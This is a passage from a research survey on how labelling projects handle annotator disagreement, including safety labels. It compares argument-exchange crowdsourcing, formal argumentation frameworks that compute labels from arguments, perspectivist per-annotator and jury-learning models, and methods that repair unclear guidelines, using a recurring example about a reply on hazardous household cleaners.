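The main experiment used 23 sentences, 20 of which came from MicroTalk. Thirty-eight annotators discussed the sentences in Cicero, each working on a batch of seven or eight. Another 12 worked through all 23 in a new implementation of MicroTalk. Annotators' accuracy rose from their first labels by 16.7 percentage points in the Cicero group and 6.8 in the MicroTalk group. The difference was statistically significant, despite the small samples. When the researchers combined the annotators' labels, Cicero was still about five points more accurate, even if MicroTalk had the same budget.

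The groups differed in more than conversation. Annotators in Cicero had 7.7 discussions on average, about one per sentence, and could discuss a sentence with several partners. Those in the MicroTalk group received 16.8 opposing reasons, about three for every four sentences. Annotators earned 50 cents for a discussion and five cents for reconsidering alone. Most of the sentences came from MicroTalk, so the right answer was again "true" in at least 20 of the 23 cases.

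Discussions took 225.3 seconds on average, compared with 13.6 seconds for reconsidering alone. Annotators spent much of the extra time waiting for their partner to reply. Chen and colleagues accept that this is too expensive for many purposes. They suggest that a developer who only needs training data may get better value from a larger number of imperfect labels. They recommend argument for the hardest work, such as building difficult test sets, and for high-stakes decisions where an explanation is useful. Some safety labelling fits that description, notably the test items developers use to decide whether a model is ready for release.

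The second experiment used word puzzles based on the board game Codenames. Annotators had to find the word related to one of the positive clues but to none of the negative ones. In a practice puzzle, the choices were "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed". "Business" and "knot" each fit a positive clue, but "business" is also related to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer was "card". The real puzzles had seven to ten choices.

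Twelve annotators each answered seven of these puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% (56 of 84 answers) before discussion to 98.8% (83 of 84) afterwards. No comparison group had a second try without discussion, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the discussion itself. The puzzles were also ideal for argument, because the researchers had made sure that each had a single best answer and had prepared an objection to every wrong one. A single fact, such as that a knot is a unit of speed, could settle a disagreement.

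The researchers also read the transcripts of 147 discussions about sentences and 38 about puzzles, and recorded why annotators changed their answers:

| Reason for the change | Sentences | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced by an argument | 79% | 55% |
| Learned something about the rules | 18% | 17% |
| Agreed on what a concept in the item meant | 3% | 28% |

These figures suggest that annotators responded to what their partners wrote and did not simply give in. But the categories do not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. In 16% of the sentence discussions that ended on the right label, someone mentioned a point from an earlier discussion, so arguments sometimes spread from one pair to the next.

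If annotators learned the rules from each other, a project could eventually stop paying for discussions. Many pilot participants said that they understood the task better afterwards. Chen and colleagues tested this by having annotators label four new sentences alone. The discussion group scored 73.9%, the MicroTalk group 69.3%, and annotators who had experienced neither procedure 66.7%. These differences were not statistically significant, and four sentences are too few to show much either way.

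### Larger tests of live discussion

*Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) provides stronger evidence that discussion can help. The researchers recruited 388 annotators to identify dog breeds, 382 to read licence plates and 250 to transcribe short audio clips. Each annotator was assigned four items to complete alone and two with a partner, and the researchers randomised which came first. Annotators did not know the order in advance, so those who disliked discussion had no reason to drop out of one group more than the other. For each shared item, both partners answered alone, saw each other's answers, chatted for up to two minutes and then submitted final answers separately.

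Discussion reduced errors in all three tasks. In the dog-picture task, it also corrected some shared mistakes that voting could not fix. When annotators worked alone, the majority chose the wrong breed for about 20% of the pictures, and adding more annotators did not help. After they discussed the pictures, the figure was about 10%.

Most of the improvement came after the conversation began. In the transcripts, annotators shared useful information. One, for example, explained that a speaker pronounces "w" as "v". Annotators who knew they would have a partner may also have tried harder. They spent longer on their first answers, but those answers were significantly better only in the audio task. People who worked alone could not revise their answers, so a second look may account for part of the difference.

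Discussion by itself did not make annotators better at working alone afterwards. In further experiments by Ho and Yin, people compared the nutritional content of two meals. After a discussion, they improved on later items only if an expert then explained the right answer and the later items involved the same concept. In a follow-up with 494 people, those who received only the explanation made errors on 22.7% of later items, compared with 27.3% for those who also had the discussion. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to use discussion as training when an explanation is available.

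A second project by the same two researchers was less encouraging. In *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) taught annotators to distinguish two styles of computer-generated faces. Some annotators trained on examples that differed mainly in skin colour and others on examples that differed mainly in hair colour, so partners could have complementary knowledge. Among the 392 annotators with valid data, those who discussed the faces were somewhat more accurate overall, but discussion between partners with different training brought no gain on the difficult items, and these pairs did no better than pairs with the same training.

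In the second experiment, 331 annotators decided whether political news statements were factual claims or opinions. The correct answers were known from earlier survey research. Discussion produced no significant improvement, whether or not the partners shared political views.

Duan and colleagues suspect that their two-minute discussions were too short. Partners exchanged about three messages per item, and the transcripts show that some never understood each other. In Cicero, discussions about sentences averaged 7.5 messages, in addition to the written reasons that partners saw at the start. Cicero also paired only people who disagreed and taught them how to argue beforehand, whereas Duan's team paired people at random.

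How much discussion helps may also depend on why an item is hard. The "lived in" sentences were hard because annotators overlooked a rule, and anyone who remembered the rule could point it out. The hardest faces differed only slightly in both skin and hair colour, so neither partner may have had much to point out. If so, discussion should help more when annotators have missed something in the guidelines than when the item gives them very little to go on.

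### Live or delayed, and what to keep

Live discussion lets annotators ask questions and correct misunderstandings, but both have to be available at the same time. For crowdworkers, this means waiting and extra pay. Delayed exchanges avoid the waiting but usually limit annotators to one reason and one response. Cicero's method does not strictly require live chat. Chen and colleagues expect that a version in which partners reply in their own time would be much cheaper, but they did not build one.

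Delayed exchange can also help when the guidelines are incomplete. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) notes that annotators may interpret the same concept differently in this situation, and that screening out those who deviate can mean rejecting honest work. Its annotators vote, explain their votes and then choose categories after seeing other people's explanations, which the project can keep as guidance for later annotators. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a live version of the same idea, which reserves discussion for items where disagreement is the main source of uncertainty. Participants write a guideline for similar cases rather than settling the item's label, so one discussion can be useful many times.

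Small teams can hold a meeting. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a set of labelled contributions to citizen consultations in France, four of the five annotators met after completing a third of the work and discussed contributions they had labelled very differently. The annotators' median accuracy at classifying parts of a text rose from 0.63 to 0.77, but the mean rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. With so few annotators and no comparison group, practice could explain the change as easily as the meeting. Language models can also debate disputed labels, and *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) describes a system in which several models do so in imitation of human annotators.

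MicroTalk and Cicero both used items with a known answer. Schaekermann et al. (2018) criticise earlier work, including MicroTalk, for focusing on correctness and assuming that every disagreement can be resolved. That assumption is reasonable for the "lived in" task, because the guidelines determined the answer even when most annotators missed it. The guidelines also determine some safety labels. For example, the seven annotators who overlook the exception for ordinary safety warnings have made a mistake that their colleagues can demonstrate.

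The annotators who disagree about whether the reply to the worried parent gives "material" help can exchange reasons in the same way, and one side may persuade the other. But until the developer defines "material", q may have no measurable value.

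## Formal models of a dispute over a label

MicroTalk and Cicero both produce a final label by aggregating annotators' labels. Arguments may change annotators' minds, but the software does not use them to calculate the result. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents disputes as mathematical structures, can derive a label from the arguments themselves or show when they do not determine one.

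### Arguments and attacks

The standard model is the argumentation framework, which Dung (1995) introduced in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, and it leaves out their content.

The dispute about household cleaners might contain four arguments:

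- A: The reply names a toxic mixture, so it is unsafe.
- B: The bottles carry the same warning, so the reply gives no material help. (B attacks A.)
- C: The reply adds quantities, which the bottles leave out. (C attacks B.)
- D: The text of the reply contains no quantities. (D attacks C.)

Dung defines which arguments a reasonable person could accept together:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another argument in it (or itself).
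- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set attacks all of that argument's attackers. An argument without attackers is always acceptable.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if all its arguments are acceptable with respect to it, so that the set can defend itself.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- The grounded extension is the result of a cautious procedure. Start with the empty set, collect every argument that is acceptable with respect to it, and repeat with the new set until nothing changes.

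F(S) is the set of arguments that are acceptable with respect to a set S. Only D has no attackers, so F(∅) = {D}. D attacks C, the only attacker of B, so F({D}) = {B, D}. Applying F again adds nothing, because only C could defend A against B, and C is not in the set. The grounded extension is therefore {B, D}, which is also the only preferred extension.

A project still needs a rule for turning this set of arguments into a label. *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (2024) describes labellings that mark each argument "in", "out" or "undecided". Here, an argument is in if it belongs to the grounded extension, out if an argument in that extension attacks it, and undecided otherwise. The developer could call the reply unsafe if A is in, safe if A is out, and unresolved if A is undecided. Since B is in and attacks A, A is out and the label is "safe".

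The label would have been different at earlier points in the dispute:

| Arguments made so far | Grounded extension | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | unsafe |
| A, B | {B} | safe |
| A, B, C | {A, C} | unsafe |
| A, B, C, D | {B, D} | safe |

The number of people who make an argument does not affect the result. If nine annotators repeated A, B would still defeat it. But the result depends heavily on whether someone makes the decisive argument. If nobody had pointed out that the text contains no quantities, the label would have been "unsafe".

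The model also does not check facts. C and D contradict each other, so they could have attacked each other. The grounded extension would then have been empty, and {A, C} and {B, D} would both have been preferred extensions. The attack runs only from D to C because anyone can see that D is true by reading the reply, which a person has to do before the calculation starts.

### When no argument has the last word

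Now suppose that no fact settles the matter and two arguments remain, each attacking the other. The misuse argument is that the reply is unsafe because the list could help a poisoner. The information argument is that the reply is safe because parents need the list to prevent accidents.

The cautious procedure cannot start, because both arguments have an attacker and the empty set attacks nothing, which leaves the grounded extension empty. Each argument can defend itself, but the two conflict, so there are two preferred extensions, one containing only the misuse argument and the other only the information argument. Dung's example of this structure is the "Nixon diamond", in which Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and not a pacifist because he is a Republican. *Value-based Argumentation* explains that the grounded approach accepts neither side of such a dilemma, while the preferred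 approach allows either but gives no reason to choose.

Under the three-way rule, the reply is unresolved. A simpler rule, which labels every reply safe unless an accepted argument shows otherwise, would have returned "safe" and hidden that the arguments had not settled the question. A more cautious developer might make "unsafe" the default. Either default could be sensible, but choosing one is a policy decision that does not follow from the arguments.

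Another argument can break the deadlock. In one of Dung's examples, two people from warring countries each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise their own. One then adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This new argument attacks only the opponent's argument, so the speaker's original argument prevails until someone answers the new one.

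Loops of attacks between arguments are a sign that a dispute may not have a single resolution. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) proves that a finite framework in which no argument attacks itself can have several preferred extensions only if it contains a loop with an even number of attacks. If the framework has no loops, it has exactly one preferred extension, which a computer can find in time proportional to the number of attacks. Bench-Capon calls a dispute with a single preferred extension "resoluble". Resolubility is a property of the arguments and does not predict whether annotators will agree, since they may still disagree when the arguments are conclusive or agree when they are not.

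### Ranking the values

Bench-Capon considers people who accept the same facts but disagree about what to do. In his example, one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its intended effect, and both consider equality and enterprise good, but they disagree about which matters more.

His value-based framework adds to Dung's a list of values, a record of which value each argument promotes, and a set of audiences that each rank the values differently. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Deleting the failed attacks and calculating the preferred extension as before gives the arguments that the audience should accept. Each ranking gives exactly one preferred extension, provided that no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments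 with the same value.

In the household cleaners example, an audience that ranks preventing misuse first deletes the information argument's attack on the misuse argument, so the misuse argument wins and the label is "unsafe". An audience that ranks giving safety information first deletes the opposite attack, and the label is "safe".

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it wins under every ranking, and subjectively acceptable if it wins under some. An objectively acceptable argument isn't necessarily true. Both arguments about the cleaners are subjectively acceptable.

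People who rank values differently may still agree on part of a dispute. Bench-Capon discusses a case from legal philosophy in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, enters Carla's house and uses hers. One argument, based on the value of life, is that Hal may do this to save himself. An argument based on property attacks it, because Hal is infringing Carla's rights. A second property argument attacks the first, because Hal does not infringe her rights if he compensates her. Whether life or property ranks higher, Hal may take the insulin and should pay for it. Someone then objects to the demand for compensation because nobody should die from being too poor to pay. Hal may still take the insulin under either ranking, but he now has to pay for it only if property ranks above life.

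Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank first. He argues that people may choose between life and property, but denying a fact is wishful thinking. If two factual claims conflict and nobody knows which is true, each attacks the other, so even a single ranking of values can have several preferred extensions.

### What a two-to-one vote leaves out

Suppose one more fact is relevant to the cleaners: whether the bottles list every mixture in the reply. If they do, a poisoner learns nothing new, and the misuse argument fails under every ranking. If they don't, the label depends on the ranking. Three annotators vote without looking at the bottles:

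| Annotator | Value ranked first | Assumes the bottles list the mixtures | Vote | Label if they do | Label if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | preventing misuse | yes | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 2 | giving safety information | no | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | preventing misuse | no | unsafe | safe | unsafe |

The vote is two to one for "safe". If the annotators check the bottles, it becomes either unanimous for "safe" or two to one for "unsafe". Annotators 1 and 3 voted differently although they rank the values in the same way. Annotators 1 and 2 both voted "safe", but for different reasons, so they could disagree once the bottles are checked.

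The same vote could have come from three people who all knew the bottles don't list the mixtures, if two of them ranked safety information first. Checking facts would then change nothing, and a panel with a different mix of rankings would produce a different label from the same arguments. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell whether the project needs to check the bottles or decide which value takes priority.

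### What people must supply

The calculation is mechanical, but someone must first use judgement to extract the arguments from what annotators write, which may be vague or leave the main point unstated. Leaving out a single argument can reverse the label, as the four-step dispute shows.

Someone must also decide which arguments attack which. Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute agree on this, but annotators often won't. In the original example, an annotator could accept that the bottles carry the warning but deny that this makes the reply any less helpful to a poisoner. B would then no longer attack A, which changes the grounded extension from {B, D} to {A, B, D} and the label from "safe" to "unsafe", though nobody has changed their mind about a fact. Whether B attacks A depends on what "material" means, so whoever draws the attack has already decided part of the dispute.

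Assigning and ranking values requires similar judgements. Bench-Capon assigns one value to each argument, but the information argument could promote both access to information and children's safety. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends his theory to allow this. Someone then has to rank the values, and may lack the authority to do so. Testing every ranking is easy with two values, but five values have 120 possible rankings. A ranking also ignores quantities such as probability. If preventing misuse ranks first, the misuse argument defeats the information argument whether the chance of a poisoning is one in a hundred or one in a billion, though most developers would presumably want that difference to matter.

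### Systems that compute verdicts from arguments

Dung's framework cannot represent support or degrees of strength. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) argues for adding support links and probabilities. Several recent systems use both support links and numerical strengths.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, have a language model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then calculates the strength of the claim. Let v₀ be the claim's starting score. The formula combines the strengths v₁, v₂, … of the attacking arguments into

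v_a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

and combines the supporting arguments into v_s in the same way. The final strength is

v₀ − v₀(v_a − v_s) if the attackers are at least as strong, and

v₀ + (1 − v₀)(v_s − v_a) if the supporters are stronger.

The claim counts as true if the result is above 0.5. For example, suppose the claim is that the reply to the parent is unsafe, and it starts with a neutral score of 0.5. If the supporting argument scores 0.8 and the attacking argument 0.9, the result is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the label is "safe". If a user thinks the attacking argument is weaker and lowers its score to 0.6, the result becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the label changes to "unsafe". Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument that favours the claim can never weaken the claim. The user can therefore see which score to dispute and which way the result will move,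 which is an advantage over asking a model for a verdict.

Unlike Dung's framework, this formula gives repeated arguments extra weight. Three supporting arguments that each score 0.5 combine to 0.875, even if they make the same point in different words. A project that used it on annotators' reasons would have to merge duplicates or accept a form of vote counting.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false claims adapted from three question-answering datasets, including one based on medical exams. Its accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary prompting, but only when the model also scored the claim directly. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5 and had one argument on each side, the method was less accurate in 21 of 22 comparisons than asking the model directly. The models' direct assessments of the claims evidently contained information that their arguments and argument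 scores did not capture. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might produce better arguments.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several models, which makes it more like a panel of annotators. Three small models write arguments about a claim, the software merges them into one structure, and a stronger model scores them. With a neutral starting score, accuracy on the three sets of claims was 71.5%, 69.5% and 58.0%, compared with 72.4%, 64.2% and 57.0% for a majority vote of the small models. The vote did not use the stronger model, so this comparison favours MArgE. A fairer baseline used the same scorer, calculated a separate verdict from each model's arguments and then took a majority vote. It reached 68.3%, 66.1% and 56.8%, so pooling the arguments before reaching a verdict added about one to three percentage points.

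Letting the stronger model also score the claim raised accuracy by much more, about 13 points on average. On the medical claims, however, MArgE reached at most 73.3%, below the 76.0% the stronger model reached alone.

Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, simulated a machine and a human who start with different arguments and scores. They take turns contributing arguments, and each decides how much weight to give the other's. The conflict counts as resolved when both are on the same side of the disputed claim.

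When the machine could present up to four arguments at once and the simulated human did not reply, the two resolved 13.9% of conflicts. This fell to 5.3% when the human marked down every new argument by 0.4, to model confirmation bias. When both could argue and the machine fully trusted whatever it learned, they resolved 55.5%, but it was usually the machine that changed its position. Choosing the argument with the greatest expected effect resolved more conflicts than choosing the strongest one (48.4% compared with 42.2%). Rago and colleagues generated the arguments and scores at random, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. They also assume that both sides agree on which arguments attack which.

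Human annotators did not exchange arguments in any of these three experiments. A limited search found no project that has used such a framework to compute annotation labels, including safety labels. Freedman's and Ng's teams tested only factual claims with known answers, and a dispute over values may not have a known answer.

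## The case for keeping the disagreement or repairing the rule

Argument exchanges are meant to bring annotators to the same label, which some researchers think is often the wrong goal. Perspectivists want to keep the differing labels because they show how different people see the item. Others see disagreement as a sign that the instructions are faulty, and would rather fix them than persuade the annotators.

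### Why perspectivists keep the labels

One perspectivist complaint is that projects dismiss dissenters too easily. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator is statistically biased if her labels are far from the group's average, and socially biased if she is prejudiced. If a project treats the average as the truth, every dissenter is statistically biased, and it becomes easy to dismiss her as prejudiced or careless when she may know more than the others. Suppose the annotator who labelled the reply about household cleaners "unsafe" used to work for a poison helpline, and knows that some people try out the mixtures they read about. Her label may be the best informed even though it is the outlier.

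Majority voting can also produce inconsistent labels from consistent annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators, so that only one is labelled "hate speech". Suppose half of a large pool of annotators always flag replies that list poisonous mixtures and the other half never do. If three randomly chosen annotators label each reply, two identical replies of this kind will receive different majority labels half the time. No annotator has contradicted themselves, but the differences have the same effect as noise on a model trained on the majority labels.

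### Predicting each annotator's label

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues avoid the problem by training a model to predict each annotator's label. A shared part of the model converts the text into a numerical representation, and a separate output layer for each annotator learns only from the items that person labelled. For a new item, the model predicts every annotator's label, and the developer can take the majority or examine how the predictions split.

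The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each judged for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. They compared the per-annotator model with one trained in the usual way, on majority labels. The per-annotator model had an F1 score of 59.5, and the majority-label model had 57.3. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags). The per-annotator model took about two minutes longer to train. Training 18 separate models took over seven times as long and scored only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

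F1 improved slightly because precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, a trade-off that would matter in safety labelling. The per-annotator model wrongly flagged fewer posts than the ordinary model, but it missed four in ten hateful posts, while the ordinary model missed about three in ten.

The split among the predicted labels may be more useful than their majority. If a of n predicted labels are "hateful", the researchers measure uncertainty as

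a(n − a) / n²,

which is 0 when the predictions are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. Uncertainty averaged 0.049 when the model's verdict matched the annotators' majority and 0.170 when it did not. It also tracked real disagreement between annotators better than two standard measures of a model's confidence. A developer could use it to send doubtful items to a person, or to flag an item even though most of the predictions are "not hateful". A project could also use it to decide which items are worth an argument exchange.

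Results were weaker on a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labelled for emotions. The per-annotator model did better than the ordinary one on two of six emotions and worse on four, though the ranges mostly overlapped. Many annotators had contributed few labels, and some had never used a particular label in the training data. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the per-annotator model did better on four of the six emotions. The method therefore suits a stable team better than a crowd of people who each label 20 replies.

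Predicted opinions can also differ from annotators' actual opinions. Every annotator who saw a Gab post declaring that it was fine to be a Nazi called it hateful, but the model predicted that only 44% of annotators would. It therefore classified the post as "not hateful", while the ordinary model flagged it.

### Choosing a jury

If the predicted annotators disagree, someone still has to decide whose predictions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, have the developer make this choice openly, by filling the seats of an imaginary jury. The developer might ask for six women and six men, or reserve four seats for people with a certain background. The software then takes three steps:

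1. It predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the new item.
2. It fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, and averages their predicted ratings.
3. It repeats this for many juries and takes the median result as the verdict. It also reports how many of the juries would have decided otherwise.

The prediction method comes from recommender systems, which predict someone's rating of a film from their past ratings and those of similar people. Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated the toxicity of each comment from 0 to 4. The model's predictions of an individual's rating of a new comment were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

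A version given an annotator's demographic groups but not their individual history was off by 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, so a developer who fills a seat by demographics alone learns rather little about how the person in it will judge.

The standard model's average error was also higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62, respectively. This supports the perspectivists' claim that a model trained on everyone's combined labels fits some groups better than others.

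The choice of jurors can determine the label. Suppose parents would on average rate the reply about household cleaners 0.6 for harmfulness on the same scale, poison specialists would rate it 1.6, and the developer counts anything above 1 as unsafe. A jury of six parents and six specialists averages 1.1, so the label is "unsafe". With eight parents and four specialists, the average is 0.93 and the label is "safe". Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which here is replacing two specialists with parents. The developer can then see how much the label depends on the jury's makeup, which under majority voting depends on who happened to sign up.

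The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose a jury for a fictional platform, and analysed 16 of the answers. The dataset's original annotators were 74% White. The moderators gave people of other races 2.9 times their share in the dataset, and their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The composition of the panel therefore matters in practice, but the researchers had no independent standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better.

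Jury learning is a vote with openly chosen weights. The software predicts what each juror would have said alone and averages the predictions, so the jurors never deliberate as real ones do. The helpline worker could be on the jury, but she couldn't tell the other jurors about the calls.

### What newer surveys and models add

Xu and Jurgens, who survey more than 110 works, report that research has since moved from predicting individual labels towards predicting the distribution of labels across a whole population. The most successful methods share information between annotators without treating them all alike. Demographic data helps on some tasks, but other studies found little gain, and a model with few examples from a group may rely on stereotypes. Language models told to play annotators with particular backgrounds have similar problems. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, the assigned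 background explained only a small fraction of the variation.

Belay and colleagues group annotators by how they label, without using demographic data. For each pair of annotators, they calculate agreement on the items that both labelled, using Cohen's kappa where each item has a single label. A clustering algorithm then puts people who usually agree into the same group, and each group gets its own label for every item it covers. The model learns perhaps three sets of labels instead of dozens, and each set is large enough to learn from. Where the same few people labelled every item, each person forms their own group.

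The researchers tried this on 40 datasets in 18 languages. On the 13 hate speech datasets, the best method averaged 73.9 on a version of the F1 score that weights all labels equally, compared with 61.2 for a model trained on majority labels. Much of that gap comes from the isiZulu dataset, where the majority model scored 21.0 and the best method 89.7. All the annotators had agreed on about 81% of the isiZulu items, so lost minority views can hardly explain the difference, and a failed training run seems more likely. Without isiZulu, the averages are 72.6 and 64.6, a smaller but still clear gain.

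Belay and colleagues scored every method by how well it reproduced majority labels, and Mostafazadeh Davani's team did the same in its main comparisons. This is an odd test for methods designed to preserve minority views. According to Fleisig and colleagues, most perspectivist papers use it because researchers lack other ways to judge a single output. The results show that keeping individual labels during training can help a model predict the majority label, but they are much weaker evidence on whether people in the minority are better off.

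### The objection to consensus, and the need to decide

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe the danger of "perspectival homogenization", which occurs when some part of an AI system's development unjustifiably excludes relevant disagreement or reduces its influence. Majority voting can exclude disagreement in this way, and averaging can reduce its influence. The loss can also happen before labelling starts, if the project recruits too few people with the relevant knowledge, or afterwards, if it publishes only the final labels.

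They regard the loss as a problem of knowledge as well as fairness, and not only in subjective tasks. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices that an AI system's output threatens someone's privacy because she knows of other datasets, unknown to her colleagues, that an attacker could combine with it. If everyone works alone, her warning may look like an eccentric opinion and be outvoted. Disagreement is also evidence about how much to trust a dataset. If annotators split on a certain type of post, users should have less confidence in a classifier trained on those posts, but a file of majority labels doesn't show the split.

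Recruiting more people from a marginalised group does not necessarily fix the problem. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that people can gain special insight into a form of oppression by thinking about it critically and resisting it together. Members of the affected group are more likely to have this insight, but don't have it automatically. A team that fills a demographic quota and assumes it has therefore gained the insight may be overconfident. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations instead.

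Arguing could also suppress minority views. If four annotators persuade the helpline worker to change her label, or just wear her down, the dataset will record a unanimous "safe". A vote would at least preserve the four-to-one split in the raw data.

Consensus can also hide who made a decision. If a project never defines hate speech and lets crowdworkers decide by vote, it has still adopted a definition, but nobody wrote it down and so nobody has to defend it. Fleisig and colleagues argue that the boundary set by such a definition is hard to locate and therefore hard to contest, even when it is plainly unfair.

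Even if the disagreement is kept, a system still has to act. The AI system either sends the parent the list of mixtures or withholds it, and a guardrail model must either block a reply or allow it. Fleisig and colleagues accept that a single output is sometimes unavoidable, but add that societies find fair terms of cooperation without agreeing on everything. They also suggest looking for outputs that satisfy both sides. A reply that tells the parent never to mix any two cleaning products, and to keep them in their original bottles, provides most of the protection without listing poisonous combinations. This approach works when a system writes its own answers, but it doesn't help an annotator who has to label an existing answer.

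Giving users different answers according to their own values doesn't avoid the decision either. As Fleisig and colleagues note, someone has to decide when personalisation is acceptable, since it could also mean repeating misinformation to a user who already believes it. In jury learning, whoever chooses the jurors makes the decision. A project that keeps every label must still decide which disagreements are legitimate. For example, a picture of a painting of a bird could reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat".

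Projects also have to distinguish dissent from carelessness. An annotator who clicks at random will disagree with the others, and a perspectivist dataset could preserve her clicks as a point of view. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding control items that all reasonable people would agree on, and checking whether annotators give the same answer twice. These checks catch random clicking, but not someone who has consistently misread the instructions. Xu and Jurgens concede that the disagreement in existing datasets may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

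### Disagreement as a fault in the instructions

Researchers who want to repair the rule argue that if two careful people read the same instructions and reach different labels, perhaps neither has made a mistake and the instructions need more work. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues gives this view some support, since detailed guidelines produced far more agreement than a one-sentence definition. This approach suits prescriptive annotation.

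Qualitative researchers in the social sciences already work in a similar way. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares qualitative methods with those in 101 papers on subjective annotation. Qualitative researchers usually write the categories themselves, apply them, and revise them as they read, until new material requires no new categories. In annotation projects, researchers usually fix the labels in advance, and the crowdworkers who apply them can do little about a doubtful case except mark it "unsure". Wan and colleagues recommend pilot rounds, labels that can change during the project, asking annotators for their reasons, and rewarding them for the extra thought. They accept that projects needing only surface-level labels may not require any of this.

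Revolt, by Chang and colleagues, applies the idea to crowdwork. Annotators vote, read one another's explanations, and then sort the disputed items into groups that they name themselves. For replies about household chemicals, the groups might be "warnings without quantities", "warnings with quantities" and "advice after an accident". The developer reviews the groups and decides how to label each one, so doesn't have to write detailed guidelines in advance.

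The explanations are therefore there to show which questions the developer has left open, not to persuade anyone, and the annotators never have to agree on the answers. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, though it cost more than ordinary crowdsourced labelling. The developer can recover part of that cost by reusing the groups. If the developer later decides that warnings with quantities are acceptable, they can relabel the whole group at once without new annotation. A version in which annotators worked together was also more accurate and cheaper than one in which they worked separately.

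Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2022), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, look for gaps in the instructions before the main labelling begins. Their workflow has three stages:

- Find: annotators read the instructions and search for items whose label seems unclear. They give each one a short tag that names the difficulty.
- Resolve: the developer chooses some of these items and decides their labels.
- Label: annotators label the full dataset, with the decided examples added to the instructions.

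In image-labelling experiments on Mechanical Turk, the clarified instructions improved accuracy. But when a developer decides how an unclear example should be labelled, a label on a similar item counts as accurate if it agrees with the developer. The workflow helps annotators learn what the developer wants, but it does not test whether the developer's decisions are right.

### Labelling by precedent

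A developer can also guide annotators with past decisions. Quanze Chen, who led the work on Cicero, and Amy Zhang proposed this in *Case Law Grounding* (2023), which borrows from legal systems where courts follow earlier judgments. A person or language model decides each new case by consulting how a community decided similar ones. Each label is then tied to particular precedents that a later reader can look up.

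Chen and Zhang measured how closely the new decisions matched the community's own. For most of the groups they tested, precedents led to more accurate decisions than written rules, both for people and for language models. Precedents may help because a community often finds it easier to judge a case than to state the principle behind its judgment. For example, moderators might agree that a warning about bleach is acceptable and a recipe for a poison is not, without being able to define "material help".

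Precedents reproduce the community's past mistakes, and a minority that lost earlier votes will keep losing if those decisions bind later ones. Annotators can also disagree about which cases are similar. One might compare the reply to the parent with an approved safety leaflet about bleach, and another might compare it with a rejected list of poisons. They would still need a reason to prefer one comparison.

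### Cases that no rule foresees

Even a carefully written rule cannot cover every case in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which clearly applies to a car but less clearly to roller skates. Suppose the developer decides that repeating a warning from a product's packaging is never material help. That settles the parent's case if the bottles list the mixtures. But another user might ask for the warnings from 50 products, ranked by how poisonous the resulting gas is. Every warning in the reply would come from a label, but the ranking could help someone in a way that no single label would.

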